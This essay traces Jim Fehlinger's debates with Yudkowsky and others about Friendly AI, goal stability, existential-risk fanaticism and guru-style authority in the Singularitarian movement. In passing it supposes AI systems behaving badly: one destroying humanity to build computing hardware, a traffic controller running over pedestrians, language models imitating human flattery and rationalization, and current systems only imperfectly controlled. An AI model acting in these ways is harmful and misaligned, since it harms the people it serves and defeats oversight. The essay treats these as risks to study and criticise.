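Yudkowsky's verdict that his plan could have killed everyone is harsher than Fehlinger's complaint about a cold-blooded attitude that would make the public distrust Singularitarians. *Creating Friendly AI* already mentions a sceptic's example of an AI that wipes out humanity while turning the solar system into computing hardware to solve a mathematical problem. That outcome would appear as enormous growth on the graph Fehlinger imagined.

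### Emotion and "human failings"

In a note to his critique of CaTAI that April, Fehlinger criticised what he saw as a wish to get rid of human "emotional weakness". CaTAI promised "freedom from human failings, and especially human politics", and a mind that could run civilisation without observer bias or the tendency to rationalize. This reminded Fehlinger of Forbin, the scientist in the film *Colossus*, who wanted "an impartial, emotionless machine". He thought the idea badly out of step with recent thinking about human intelligence. He did not explain why in the note, but Edelman's theory, in which value systems steer learning, suggests a reason.

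Yudkowsky accepted that emotions give people powerful cognitive abilities, but thought they were also the strings by which evolution manipulates human goals. He thought an AI could get the same abilities through "simple reasoning", without that manipulation. "An emotionless human is stupid", he wrote, but an AI without emotions would just reason and choose in other ways. Six days later he announced that he could "finally, FINALLY" answer Fehlinger's note, and posted ten links to his new text on Friendly AI, six of them to its chapter on anthropomorphism.

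In the version of that chapter in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argues that people misjudge AI because their instincts about other minds evolved when humans were the only intelligent beings around. He asks the reader to imagine punching an AI in the nose. A human who was punched would form fists without conscious thought. A very young AI would notice that a fist had hit its nose and decide not to stand there next time. A more experienced one would infer that the human had meant to do it, and might ask whether it ought to punch itself every so often. If it learned that being punched served no purpose, it would ask the attacker to stop wanting to punch it. Hitting back would be "an incredibly nonobvious solution", because its only obvious result is a damaged human. Retaliation benefits humans because people are less likely to hit someone who may hit back, and evolution has made retaliation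 a reflex.

Yudkowsky extended the argument to the idea of a self. Suppose an AI that controls a city's traffic needs 512 gigabytes of memory, and someone who hates it removes one gigabyte. The AI can see that it will now predict congestion less accurately, but it has no built-in reason to think that anyone is attacking *it*, as opposed to its memory or the city's traffic. It might learn about opposition from chess and then realise that it and the human are opposed in a similar way, an assumption that humans are born with. He explained observer bias similarly, as a trait that evolves in social creatures that are imperfect at deceiving one another.

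He did not conclude that a mind without human motives would be safe. In a footnote, he imagined a traffic controller that runs over pedestrians to speed up traffic, simply because it has never considered that this is bad.

The argument answers part of the objection, because the values in Edelman's theory need not resemble anger or pride. Darwin III had only very simple values, and an AI's goals could serve the same purpose. But Yudkowsky had no working system to show that reasoning could replace everything else that emotion does for human thought.

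His argument is weaker for an AI that learns from people. He conceded that a real seed AI would have searched the internet and found "thousands, if not millions" of hints that humans punch back, but he treated this as a side issue. It is central for today's language models, because they learn by predicting human writing. Although they did not evolve, they can reproduce the habits of people who did, including flattery and rationalization.

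Fehlinger seems never to have addressed the reply. In a comment on Carrico's *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue* (2008), a post on the blog Amor Mundi, someone who had also been swept along by "Staring into the Singularity" in 1997 wrote that he had not "bothered with" Friendly AI. The commenter was probably Fehlinger.

### Guarantees

By 2007 the argument had moved to Amor Mundi. The archived copy of one long thread there omits the commenters' names, but the evidence strongly suggests that Fehlinger wrote the critical comments. Another participant calls the critic "James", and under Carrico's *A Superlative Schema* (2007), a commenter with the username "jimf" posted long quotations in the same style, beginning with one from the philosopher William James.

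In the thread, Fehlinger reproduced an exchange from May 2004 on SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity. Michael Wilson, who was then active in Singularity Institute circles, had written that the right approach was to make it "theoretically impossible" for an AI to leave the set of states that its designers define as desirable. He thought this would be hideously difficult. Goertzel suspected that it was impossible for a highly intelligent, self-modifying system, because such a system would always have some chance of reaching any state its hardware allowed. He concluded that designers would have to work with probabilities. Yudkowsky found this odd. He joked that if Goertzel was right, he would have to fear deciding to turn himself into a pumpkin once he became smart enough. He argued that intelligence is the power to choose between futures, so it ought to make the outcome less random.

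Fehlinger presented this as a "quote without comment", but just before it he had quoted James's *Pragmatism*, which describes a rationalist temperament that wants a principle to make "all good things certain, and all bad things impossible". James contrasted people who insist that the world must be saved with people content to believe that it may be.

The comparison does not answer the technical point. Programmers can prove that certain errors will never occur in a program, provided that the hardware works, and such a proof is valid whatever the programmer's temperament. Whether anyone could do the same for a mind that rewrites itself depends on how the risk changes from one rewrite to the next. Suppose each rewrite has a probability *p* of corrupting the AI's goals. The chance that they survive *n* rewrites is then

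(1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a thousand, the goals have about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rewrites, and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand. But if each rewrite improves the AI enough to halve the risk of the next, the risks total at most 1/1000 + 1/2000 + 1/4000 + …, or one in 500, however many rewrites follow. Goertzel's claim that the risk is never zero is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky's claim that greater intelligence need not increase it. However, the pumpkin joke covers only what an AI would choose, not hardware faults or mistakes about what a rewrite will do.

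The dispute was also practical. As Yudkowsky understood him, Goertzel thought programmers would have to learn about AI morality by raising a young AI, and could not work out a full theory first. By the end of 2004 Yudkowsky wanted such a theory, and wanted to use only algorithms he understood and to avoid "probabilistic self-modification". Neither man had settled the question. Goertzel (2008) returned to it in a paper on whether self-modifying systems keep their goals, and warned readers not to let the equations fool them into thinking he had proved anything.

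Fehlinger's comparison is stronger against the words "that you define as desirable" in Wilson's proposal. A proof that an AI will stay within a definition is only as good as the definition, and Yudkowsky was still changing his. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) described the aim of Friendly AI as it stood that same May. Yudkowsky joked that the text should last until late June, when he planned "to have an unexpected insight", and then added that it had taken two days. This suggests he did not think he had the final system. *Creating Friendly AI* does describe an AI that "creates zero risk", but only in a passage about imagining perfection before making any compromises, with a footnote saying that a programmer who felt no anxiety would be "very far from perfect".

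Yudkowsky's wish for certainty also came from discovering how wrong he had been. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he decided that the only safe rule for his younger self would have been not to proceed until he knew "positively that the ground is safe". The AI researcher Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the cautious would probably not be first. Another commenter replied that getting somewhere faster is pointless without knowing that the outcome will be good. So far Legg's forecast has held up well. The leading systems of 2026 are powerful, but no one can give the kind of guarantee Wilson wanted. Their developers rely on training, testing and monitoring, which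 at best make bad behaviour less likely.

### Fanaticism and the lone amateur

Fehlinger's main opponent in the 2007 thread, a commenter using the name "Utilitarian", was persuaded by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument for giving overwhelming priority to "existential risk", the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Fehlinger saw this as an "invitation to fanaticism" because the priority rested on "extremely, extremely dubious technological projections".

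Fehlinger quoted a 1959 interview in which Bertrand Russell recommended acting only on what one thinks is probably true, and holding back if a mistake would be "utterly disastrous". Russell said that burning heretics would have been good if the theology behind it had been completely true, but that the slightest chance of error made it wrong. He defined fanaticism as thinking one matter so important that it outweighs everything else, and said that groups of fanatics feel cosy together and almost inevitably come to hate outsiders.

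Utilitarian replied that Russell's rule would forbid giving to malaria or cancer research and nearly all political action, since the chance that one person's efforts will change a policy is closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51. Utilitarian saw no moral difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it, so holding back could be as bad as acting. Utilitarian also argued that if a million dollars would save a hundred times as many lives in Botswana as in San Francisco, all of it should go to Botswana, and that most people would find this view fanatical even though it involves no hatred of anyone.

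The objection about charity works only against the first half of Russell's rule. The second half does not forbid donating to malaria research or paying someone to study the dangers of AI, because a donation that achieves nothing is wasteful but not disastrous. It would forbid building a superintelligence based on a theory that might be wrong, which is close to what Yudkowsky had concluded about his own plans. The rule gives no guidance when both acting and holding back could end in disaster.

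Utilitarian also asked what "extremely, extremely" meant as a number and which projections Fehlinger had in mind. He wanted to separate disagreements about technology from disagreements about values. The number matters because even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive in 2007 amounted to more than 6,000 expected deaths. Fehlinger replied that a number would only give a false sense of precision. This is a reasonable worry, since with large enough stakes even an invented probability can seem to justify almost anything.

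As an example of a projection, Fehlinger recalled that in 2004 Wilson had reproached himself on SL4 for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to code an AI, and that no one on the list seemed to find this outrageous. Fehlinger inferred that the institute's followers thought a single enthusiastic amateur might create an AI by accident over a holiday. "If you want a number," he wrote, "call the probability a fat zero." Utilitarian agreed that the chance was close to zero.

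One post and the list's silence are weak evidence of what a whole group believed. Yudkowsky later described an unnamed man who had said much the same thing after Yudkowsky convinced him that he needed to take Friendly AI into account. When Yudkowsky came to regret his own early plans, he thought it would be "too prideful" to say he had almost destroyed the world.

Utilitarian based the case for working on AI risk on the chance that a serious non-profit project could succeed, and on the hope that published research would lead future corporate or military projects to take safety into account. Neither reason depended on the amateur, so Fehlinger's "fat zero" does not address them.

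Both commenters were right about the amateur, since the leading systems of 2026 come from companies that spend billions of dollars on computing. The wider claim that advanced AI could endanger humanity is much harder to dismiss than it was in 2007, because AI systems now do a growing share of the leading laboratories' own research and the methods for controlling them are imperfect. Utilitarian had wished for a professional survey of AI researchers' opinions, like those on climate change. When the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 2,000 of them in 2023, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control was 5%. These figures are guesses and the respondents disagreed widely, but few would have put the risk at zero.

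One can take the risk seriously without making it the single overriding priority, which Russell would have called fanatical. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) shares Bostrom's long-term outlook but argues against his principle, because people can also improve the distant future by means other than preventing a catastrophe. On this account, an exclusive focus on existential risk would make sense if almost all likely futures were either very good or very poor.

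## The charge of guru authority and the comments at Amor Mundi

Russell's warning was about fanatics in general. Fehlinger also made a more specific charge in 2007 on Amor Mundi, Dale Carrico's blog, that Yudkowsky's followers had stopped checking what their leader told them. Carrico taught rhetoric in California and had spent several years attacking what he called "superlative" talk about technology. In *A Superlative Schema*, he argued that futurists turn three traditional attributes of God into engineering goals: omniscience into superintelligence, omnipotence into vastly extended powers and lifespans, and perfect benevolence into an abundance that ends scarcity. He thought these goals got their emotional appeal from religion and their plausibility from ordinary science, medicine and public investment.

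Carrico's main objection was political. In *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), he argued that there is no such thing as technology in general, only particular devices and techniques that help some people and may harm others. He thought talk of inevitable progress hides who gains. In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007), he said he wrote about such small groups because their preference for expert rule over democratic debate suited powerful interests, and because an extreme version of an ideology makes the mainstream version easier to understand. His technical judgment was less reliable. In 2013 he wrote that faster chips were no more likely to produce a superintelligence soon than a growing pile of sand, but growth in computing power turned out to be one of the main reasons AI improved.

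Fehlinger shared some of Carrico's politics, but he was more interested in how intelligent people had become so sure of themselves, and whether anyone close to Yudkowsky could tell him he was wrong. Carrico's posts strengthen the case that Fehlinger wrote the unsigned comments in the long 2007 thread, since Carrico called one regular commenter "JimF" and gave the name Jim Fehlinger in *From Future Shock to Future Fatigue*.

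### A leader who cannot be corrected

Fehlinger took the charge from *The Guru Papers* (1993), a book on authoritarian power by Joel Kramer and Diana Alstad. They define a cult as a group whose leader is "unchallengeable and considered infallible", and call any such leader a guru. Utilitarian had argued in the thread that a resemblance to religion proves little, since people take antibiotics and homeopathic remedies for much the same reasons and only the evidence distinguishes the two. Utilitarian added that critics could find religious motives in environmentalism, socialism or the animal welfare movement. Fehlinger replied that nobody inside the movement was examining the evidence impartially, "because of the cultism".

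He then quoted Kramer and Alstad on how a leader can end up in this position without setting out to deceive anyone. They thought the worst trap for gurus was believing they could no longer fool themselves. Gurus who claim this must claim it for the future too, because nobody would follow a teacher who might be deluded tomorrow. Followers who accept the claim assume the guru knows better than they do, so the guru can dismiss any contrary evidence as ordinary people's misunderstanding. Kramer and Alstad called this a "feedback-proof system" and said it also isolates gurus, who cannot learn from followers and see other gurus as rivals.

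Fehlinger's main evidence was an exchange on SL4 in January 2002. Goertzel had told Yudkowsky that everyone's motives, "even yours", are a mixture of altruistic and individual ones. Yudkowsky answered that his were not mixed. He said he understood how large a claim this was, and invited Goertzel to name one thing Yudkowsky had done in the past year from any motive but altruism. Goertzel objected that people can sincerely believe themselves wholly altruistic and be wrong. He suggested that Yudkowsky might enjoy being more altruistic than others without noticing that he enjoyed it.

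Yudkowsky denied this, saying that he instead enjoyed using a skill that had taken him a long time to acquire. He said he had spent a couple of years clearing out motives such as ego gratification, and a couple more before he could admit to himself that he had largely succeeded. Now he said openly that he was "a complete strategic altruist". Goertzel replied that the simple traps are the hardest to avoid. He thought some people become fairly altruistic, but never completely.

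Goertzel had the stronger argument. Yudkowsky's evidence came from years of introspection, but Goertzel doubted that this introspection was reliable. The invitation to find a counterexample did not help much either, because other people can see what someone does but not why.

Still, Yudkowsky claimed less than Kramer and Alstad's guru does. He said his knowledge of his own mind was incomplete and that he had a sense of where the gaps were. He was also talking about his motives, and a person with pure motives can be completely wrong about AI. At the end of that year he rejected his own early plans, which suggests that his system was not closed to all correction. But he found the error himself, so this is weaker evidence that other people could correct him.

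Even Utilitarian did not defend the self-description. The claim that one man combined extreme ability, altruism and success in overcoming bias was, Utilitarian wrote, among Yudkowsky's "most suspect claims", because these qualities are only loosely correlated. The reasoning follows from the probability of a conjunction:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Here A is the ability, B the altruism and C the freedom from bias, and the vertical bar means "given". Utilitarian put the leading Singularitarians' ability at around one in ten thousand. Suppose that one person in a thousand is completely altruistic, that one in a thousand is almost free from bias, and that these traits are independent of each other and of ability. Then one person in ten billion would have all three, and fewer than ten billion people are alive. The one-in-a-thousand figures are invented, and any positive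 correlation would improve the odds. But someone who claims all three traits needs much better evidence than someone who claims only to be very clever.

### From one man to a movement

Yudkowsky's opinion of himself cannot show that he led a cult, because Kramer and Alstad's definition of a cult depends on how followers treat the leader. The 2002 exchange counts against the charge. Goertzel contradicted Yudkowsky on a public list and called the discussion of his psyche mildly absurd, yet the Singularity Institute later made Goertzel its director of research. But Goertzel had his own AI project and reputation, so he had less to lose than a young volunteer would have.

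A proper test would look at whether ordinary members spoke up when they disagreed with Yudkowsky, and how others treated them afterwards. The thread contains little such evidence apart from the list's silence about Michael Wilson. Someone linked to a blog post wishing Yudkowsky a happy birthday, and another commenter answered, reasonably, that people do wish their friends a happy birthday. A third pointed out that a self-described "unknown fellow" had written below the post that there had probably never been a genius like Yudkowsky. This was uncritical admiration, but a stranger's compliment doesn't show how the people at the institute behaved.

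Utilitarian asked Fehlinger which movement he meant. Utilitarian argued that if it included Kurzweil, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Sandberg, Goertzel, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, it had no single guru, and its leading figures criticized one another's ideas. Utilitarian granted that Kurzweil, Goertzel and Yudkowsky each had some uncritical fans, but thought the most capable of the less famous Singularitarians considered none of them infallible. Many of the people worried about AI had come from work on global poverty, ethics or climate change, and some gave money anonymously.

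This answers a charge against Singularitarians in general well, but it works less well against a charge about the people around one institute, since a cult can exist inside a varied movement. Fehlinger moved between the two charges. His own source also gives Utilitarian some support. Kramer and Alstad observed that gurus avoid each other's company because their followers would watch to see who did better, whereas Yudkowsky and Goertzel argued on the same mailing list for years.

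Utilitarian wanted people smarter than the existing leaders to examine the problem, and said the institute's mission had a substantial chance of success only if it attracted many of the world's best minds. "Do you realize how much like cultspeak this sounds?" Fehlinger asked. Utilitarian replied that the point was nearly the opposite, since none of the present leaders was indispensable. If they proved less competent than they seemed, Utilitarian said, the money could go elsewhere, for example to university chairs in machine ethics.

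Fehlinger also compared inviting cleverer people to asking them to study the Scientologists' case against psychiatry, and suspected that really smart people had better things to do. This makes his charge almost impossible to refute, and leaves him as hard to correct as the guru he criticizes. If insiders cannot judge the arguments because they belong to a cult, and outsiders should not waste their time on them, nobody is left to judge them. The thread also contains the language of personality disorder, but this is only opinion, since nobody can diagnose a person from their writings.

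Another commenter, Eric Yu, questioned whether being like a cult mattered. He wrote in a comment on Carrico's *Superlative Church* (2007) that a group is good or bad because of what it does, not how it is organized. "jimf" answered "Like hell it is" and held that all cults encourage their followers to give up independent judgment. Both had a point. The way a group is organized affects whether it will notice its mistakes, so it matters even before the group has done anything. But it has no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous.

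In the post, Carrico offered an explanation that does not require a guru. He thought people who build an identity around a particular future come to hear criticism of it as persecution, and that they grow less willing to question the forecast because it holds the group together. Giulio Prisco, the transhumanist he was arguing with, had objected to Carrico's insulting tone. In the comments, Prisco compared Carrico's attitude to homophobia, while admitting that the harm was not remotely comparable. Carrico's explanation fits a movement with several quarrelling leaders better than Kramer and Alstad's does.

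A writer at The New Atlantis agreed with much of Carrico's criticism of transhumanism, but thought the cult comparison in his favourite label, "Robot Cultists", was mostly wrong and said it made him sound "as insular as his targets". Fehlinger had endorsed a better standard in the comments under *A Superlative Schema*. Carrico and Utilitarian agreed there that critics should try to inhabit the views they oppose, and Fehlinger, as "jimf", then posted an essay about the notes that the novelist Ayn Rand wrote in the margins of her books. Her notes on C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* were full of insults and missed its argument. The commentary on Yudkowsky at Amor Mundi was often not much better than those notes.

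### The turn towards danger

In the comments on *A Superlative Schema*, "jimf" saw another of Kramer and Alstad's patterns in how Yudkowsky's message had changed. According to jimf, Yudkowsky first said that humanity was probably near its end in any case and had a duty to last long enough to create a greater intelligence, an idea jimf had found noble. In this account, the message then became that AI would rescue humanity and that people died with every second of delay. Finally, AI became the main threat, and the task was to prove mathematically that it would be friendly. By then, jimf's disappointment "had turned to outright scorn".

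Kramer and Alstad say that when a group stops growing, its guru tends either to make wilder promises or to predict a disaster that only the group will survive. The second does not fit Yudkowsky well. When he changed his mind, the institute was about two years old and had yet to gain most of its donors and readers, and the disaster he feared would kill his supporters along with everyone else.

The commenter also thought it "a little too convenient" for someone to say that he knew how to build an AI but could not reveal the method until he was sure it was safe. Such a person never has to produce anything. This is a fair complaint about any secret method, although the claim is given in the commenter's words, not Yudkowsky's.

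Utilitarian knew about these changes and saw them as improvements. Yudkowsky had dropped the idea that a superintelligence would make human values unimportant, and had begun to admit that other people had more of the relevant ability. Utilitarian thought this showed someone learning, while "jimf" saw the decline of a guru. Utilitarian's reading fits Kramer and Alstad's definition better, because their guru always needs to be right, and Yudkowsky kept announcing that he had been wrong.

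### Fiction and elites

Carrico also turned two of Fehlinger's later comments into posts. In January 2008, Fehlinger complained that some committed futurists had begun to dismiss science fiction as an irrational way to think about the future. He said the same people had held the opposite view ten years earlier. He suspected "sour grapes", because leading science fiction writers had not taken the futurists as seriously as the futurists expected.

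A reply apparently from Yudkowsky referred readers to his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. In it, he complained that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, people mentioned the *Terminator* films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He objected that a story is not an observation. An author chooses events because they make a good story, and a vivid scene can make one outcome seem more likely than it is and draw attention away from the others.

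Yudkowsky's rule about evidence is sound, and it does not require anyone to stop reading novels. Fehlinger was right that the change was striking in a movement that had taken the word "Singularity" from a novelist, but "sour grapes" was a guess about motive. He had himself used fiction in a way the rule permits, as evidence of what its readers hope for rather than of what will happen. In the 2007 thread he quoted a novel by John C. Wright about machine minds that stop thinking when they meet a single contradiction. He thought that science fiction and Rand's philosophy had brought this fantasy of perfect reason into discussions of AI.

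His other example was Peter Voss, an AI developer who said that Rand's theory of knowledge had inspired crucial parts of his theory of intelligence. But Voss had not deferred to Rand, and had rejected her view of free will because it would have made human-level AI impossible.

The second comment was about a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky described a private gathering of chief executives and investors. Carrico (2016) credited Fehlinger with drawing attention to the essay, then reprinted long passages from it, adding furious remarks between them. Yudkowsky had found the guests "visibly much smarter than average mortals" and also "happier and more alive", which he called much worse. He admitted that the sample was "incredibly cherry-picked".

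Carrico called this an apology for plutocracy. He suggested that the guests spoke quickly because they were used to selling things, and accepted each other's suggestions because they already agreed or wanted to flatter one another. Nothing Yudkowsky reported rules this out, and no one can judge how happy people are from meeting them at a conference. But Carrico went much too far when he called the essay's implications eventually genocidal, since the passages he reprinted recommend no policy.

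The essay does not fit the guru charge well. Yudkowsky wrote that several accomplished guests were younger than he was, and that this was when he realized his "child prodigy license" had expired. He was too impressed by the rich and successful, but he compared himself with other people and did not always rate himself higher.

### Later evidence about deference

Better evidence about followers came after Yudkowsky founded the discussion site Less Wrong in 2009. *Don’t Revere The Bearer Of Good Info*, a post from the site's first weeks, warned readers not to overrate him. It cited an experiment by the psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues (1977), who randomly divided people into questioners and contestants for a quiz. The questioners wrote hard questions from their own knowledge, and the contestants missed many of them. Observers rated the questioners as more knowledgeable, even though they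 knew the roles were random. A blogger has the same advantage because he chooses the subjects, so readers could defer to him a good deal even if he never claimed to be infallible.

Another post on the site, *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, criticized Yudkowsky for talking about his own importance in ways that put people off the subject of existential risk. It quoted him as saying that if a meteorite hit him, one colleague would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and another would have the task of recognizing "another Eliezer Yudkowsky" if one appeared. The quotation supports Fehlinger's view of how Yudkowsky saw himself. But members criticized him for it on the site he had founded, which is evidence against the idea that nobody could criticize him.

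In the January 2008 comments, a writer who was probably Fehlinger said that no respected figure outside the institute had corroborated Yudkowsky's ideas about AI. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar complaint in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), posted on Less Wrong. One of his reasons for not recommending the institute to donors was its lack of impressive endorsements. He also thought that it lacked ways of testing itself against reality, and that its staff and supporters believed in their own superior rationality without good evidence. These criticisms are close to Fehlinger's, but Karnofsky had examined the institute's arguments about AI in detail and did not use the word "cult".

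The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, said that Karnofsky's objections were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence as an organization, or mistaken in ways it had never clearly explained in writing. Less Wrong's readers made the criticism one of the site's highest-rated posts. An organization with an unchallengeable leader would hardly have responded this way. Karnofsky later changed his mind about how much AI risk mattered, and the foundation he helped lead gave the institute money, so outsiders could judge the substance after all.

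The strongest recent support for Fehlinger's worry concerns leaders other than Yudkowsky. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), Ozy Brennan, a member of the rationalist community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays, counted perhaps half a dozen small groups that had developed very strange beliefs or harmed their members. One of them, known as the Zizians, has been linked to six violent deaths. Brennan found that Yudkowsky's essays seem to promise an art of better thinking that will solve people's problems and admit them to a small elite shaping humanity's future. People who come for this are easily disappointed, and some then look for a leader who offers more. The worst groups cut members off from outside friends and jobs, and in several groups members spent very long hours analysing one another's minds.

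Brennan describes Yudkowsky as uninterested in leading a cult and surrounded by people who disagree with him, and did not find that he ran any of these groups. Half a dozen such groups may not be unusual for a community of thousands, since nobody has a good comparison. But several of them acted on a belief close to what Yudkowsky had told Goertzel in 2002, that with enough effort people can rid their own minds of self-deception. In a closed group, that belief lets whoever seems to have made the most progress tell the others what they really think.
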